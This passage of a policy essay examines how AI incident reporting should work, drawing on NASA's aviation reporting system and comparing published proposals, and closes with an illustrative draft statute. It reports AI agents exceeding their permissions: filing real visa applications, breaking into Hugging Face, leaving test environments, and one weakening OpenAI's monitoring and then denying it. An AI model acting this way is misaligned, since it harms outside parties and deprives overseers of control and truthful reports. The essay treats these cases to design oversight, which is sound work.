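Required fields reduce the number of reports that nobody can act on. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds existing safeguards and the number of people exposed.

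Long forms take time, and a developer rarely knows the root cause in the first three days. Wei and Heim suggest requiring a short first notice for severe incidents, with later amendments. This works only if the developer still has the evidence. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve.

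Whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many is a problem that Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in May and August 2026 an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Twenty separate reports would waste everybody's time, but a single report that gave only a total would hide that the behaviour came back after three months. A bundled report should therefore list the date and effect of each occurrence, as Meta's bundled CyberTipline reports list each user.

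Developers should also report how much they used their models. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a count of incidents mixes three things, which one can write as

$$\text{reports} = \text{use} \times \text{incidents per unit of use} \times \text{share reported}$$

If reports double, the technology may have become more dangerous, or people may be using it twice as much or reporting twice as often. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report both collisions and miles driven, so researchers can calculate a rate. For AI agents, companies could report the number of test runs instead of miles. Anthropic's count of three break-ins is much more informative alongside the total of about 141,000 runs.

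### Why pilots confess to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had misread the same approach instructions six weeks earlier and survived, but its warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to collect reports of such near misses in 1975. A year later it handed the reports to NASA, hoping that pilots would be more open with an agency that couldn't punish them.

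The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA removes the names before it shares anything, and sends back a dated slip that proves the person filed. The FAA can't use a report against its author, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence on four conditions:

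- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the pilot has had no other violation in the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it

In the filing model, immunity brings the harm from filing, $r$, close to zero and can make it negative. For example, a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude gains protection by reporting the error, especially if a controller may have noticed it.

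The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, including roughly 100,000 annually in recent years. NASA's analysts read each one, combine those about the same event and report urgent hazards to the FAA or others who can fix them. They fully analyse only some of the reports for the public database. Pilots can read a monthly newsletter about what others have learned. Mandated reporters of child abuse, by contrast, often complain that they never hear what happened after they reported.

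These data can't show how common an error is. People choose whether to file and are more likely to do so when they risk punishment, so errors that controllers are likely to catch will be overrepresented. Analysts also pick which reports to study in depth partly by how instructive they seem. A thousand reports of one hazard show that it happened at least several hundred times, allowing for duplicates, but the true number could be 2,000 or 200,000.

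Copies of the system have done less well. The Federal Railroad Administration started a similar programme, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective, which suggests that reporters need to see results.

Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI. ASRS can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but few companies train frontier models, and a report about agents taking over a German wiki would reveal its source even with the name removed. ASRS also protects individuals, whereas the AI incident laws require companies to report. The nearest equivalent would be a channel for engineers, who could describe a near miss without first persuading their employer to report it. Such a channel might catch many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people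 reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest.

### Protecting the report and punishing concealment

Protection from litigation mainly reduces under-reporting of a company's own failures. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Physicians may not act as they say they would, but the ASRS record supports the same conclusion.

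The protection should cover the report but not the underlying facts. A victim could then still obtain the developer's logs and question its engineers, but couldn't rely on the company's report to prove the case. Even this limited protection will make some victims' cases harder to prove. The law could withhold it, as ASRS does, when somebody is hurt or the violation is deliberate.

A penalty for concealment also encourages disclosure, because it raises the loss a company faces if someone exposes what it hid. In the earlier example, disclosure cost the company $5 million and exposure cost it $20 million, so disclosing was cheaper on average when the chance of discovery was above 25%. If protection cut the cost of disclosing to $3 million and the law added a $10 million penalty for concealment, the threshold would fall to 3/30, or 10%.

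Heavier penalties can also make companies keep worse records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies write less down when they fear lawsuits, which is another reason to require them to preserve data.

Incomplete reports call for a milder response. The receiving agency could return the report and fine the company daily until it supplied the missing information. A large fine for every missing field would encourage companies to pad their reports or delay the first notice, which is useful only if it arrives early.

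### Where the proposals disagree

The published proposals agree that governments need better information about AI incidents, but differ on how to treat near misses, which systems to cover and who should receive the reports. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, set out CSET's basic scheme, in which companies must report some incidents and may report others, and the public can also report. Their 2025 paper adds detail.

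| Proposal | Near misses | Systems covered | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Usually voluntary, possibly mandatory, without punishment | General-purpose AI | Regulators for mandatory reports, often a non-regulator for voluntary ones |
| Dixon and Frase | Mandatory | AI in all sectors | Independent outside body, with a separate agency to investigate |
| Ziosi and colleagues, for Carnegie | Main emphasis on serious incidents | Frontier models under SB 53 and similar laws | Government bodies that can verify companies' claims |
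| GovAI | Mandatory | Frontier models, including in training and internal use | Existing authorities, with independent investigations of serious cases |

Near misses matter because they are much more common than disasters. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that healthcare has up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Dixon and Frase would require companies to report near misses but leave hazards, such as an unsafe setting that hasn't yet led to any event, to voluntary reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, replies that not every near miss or worrying signal will meet the threshold for formal reporting. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a high threshold, but their objection is reasonable if near misses are anywhere near that common in AI.

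American experience supports requiring AI developers to report at least the worst near misses. Companies may ignore a voluntary scheme, as the railroads show, and AI developers compete much more fiercely than airlines do over the technology they would have to describe. So few developers would have to report that a mandate is also unlikely to produce a flood of reports, provided the law excludes attempts that ordinary safeguards easily stop.

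Wider coverage would capture harms that the state laws miss. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers can't see what people do with such models, so requiring developers to report would yield almost nothing. Reports would have to come from victims and researchers. But wider coverage would also make the base rate much lower. Wei and Heim warn that product complaints can overwhelm a system open to the public, so it makes sense to keep public reports separate from developers' reports.

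Wei and Heim's distinction between regulators and other agencies seems right for deciding who should receive reports. Companies tell a non-regulator more, but only a regulator can make an unwilling company answer. Carnegie's report, which Wei also helped to write, is more practical and treats how to triage incident information as one of the first questions California has to settle. Triage requires people who can read an AI agent's logs, and an emergency management office may not have many.

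The federal government has started to build its own reporting channel. In October 2026 a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents, and put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer. A single federal contact point could spare companies a lot of duplicate reporting. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them. But a company that sells to the military may hesitate to report its incidents to its own customer.

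### Checking what nobody reported

None of these changes would uncover an incident that the developer has missed or hidden. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to the press, whistleblowers and an attorney general who becomes suspicious. The Hugging Face attack fits this description quite well.

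Outside audits would reduce this kind of under-reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent experts who examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. The best evidence that this would help is Anthropic's fourth break-in. Staff found it while preparing material for METR's investigation, because the company looked again when it knew that somebody would check. However, audits are expensive, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to soften criticism.

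California may soon require independent testing throughout a model's development. A state report recommended it in November 2026, along with wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The shutdown power could make the incident reports less reliable, because a developer whose report can lead to a shutdown has a new reason to describe its incident as mildly as possible. The state would then depend more heavily on the independent testers.

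### One trigger, redrafted

Under SB 53's deception category, developers have to judge whether their model has shown a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The draft below replaces that judgment with events that an engineer could recognise. It is an illustration, and a real statute would need more definitions.

> A frontier developer must record any event in training, testing, internal use or public use in which its model, without permission from someone entitled to give it, does or tries to do any of the following:
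>
> 1. enter, change or disrupt somebody else's computer system
> 2. disable, evade or falsify a control, monitor or log the developer uses to supervise its models
> 3. leave the computing environment the developer assigned to it
>
> A test designed to provoke such behaviour is exempt if its effects stay inside the test environment.

What the developer does next depends on how far the event went.

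- **Full report within 72 hours**, if the event affected anyone outside the company or the model hid it from the developer. The developer must tell the affected outsiders by the same deadline.
- **Confidential report within 30 days**, if the model got past at least one safeguard but neither of those things happened. The state can't base a fine on this report.
- **Log entry for auditors**, if the first safeguard stopped the model and it didn't try to get around it.

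The deadline runs from the moment any employee responsible for the model knows of the event.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Serious incident: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Full report, and a call to Hugging Face |
| Near miss: an agent leaves its test environment and launches an attack on a hospital's server, but a firewall blocks it | Confidential report |
| Trivial event: an agent requests a forbidden web page, gets an error message and goes back to its task | Log entry |

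An agent weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then denied having done so. That incident would need a full report, regardless of anyone's view of the catastrophic risk. The visa applications would need one too, which may seem excessive for forms that nobody processed. If Anthropic had noticed the first applications in May, the State Department could have asked for a fix before August. If Anthropic noticed them only after August, the 72-hour reporting period would have started then, and one bundled report could have covered all 20.

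The draft would have made the most difference before the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet, so a confidential report would have been due by late June, about two weeks before the break-in. Writing it might have led somebody to connect the warnings, but the report might also have been dull and gone unread.

California alleges that OpenAI disclosed more than 80 losses of control. If five developers each reported 80 events a year and each event took an investigator 40 hours, the state would need nine or ten full-time investigators. The state could afford that, though the number of events could rise quickly as companies run more agents.

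The draft's weakest part is the word "permission". Users give agents broad instructions, such as "fix the server", and an agent that switches off a monitor along the way may seem to have had permission to do it. Developers would decide many of these cases in their own favour and file them as log entries, or not record them at all. Auditors would therefore need to sample the raw records of the agents' actions as well as the developer's log.
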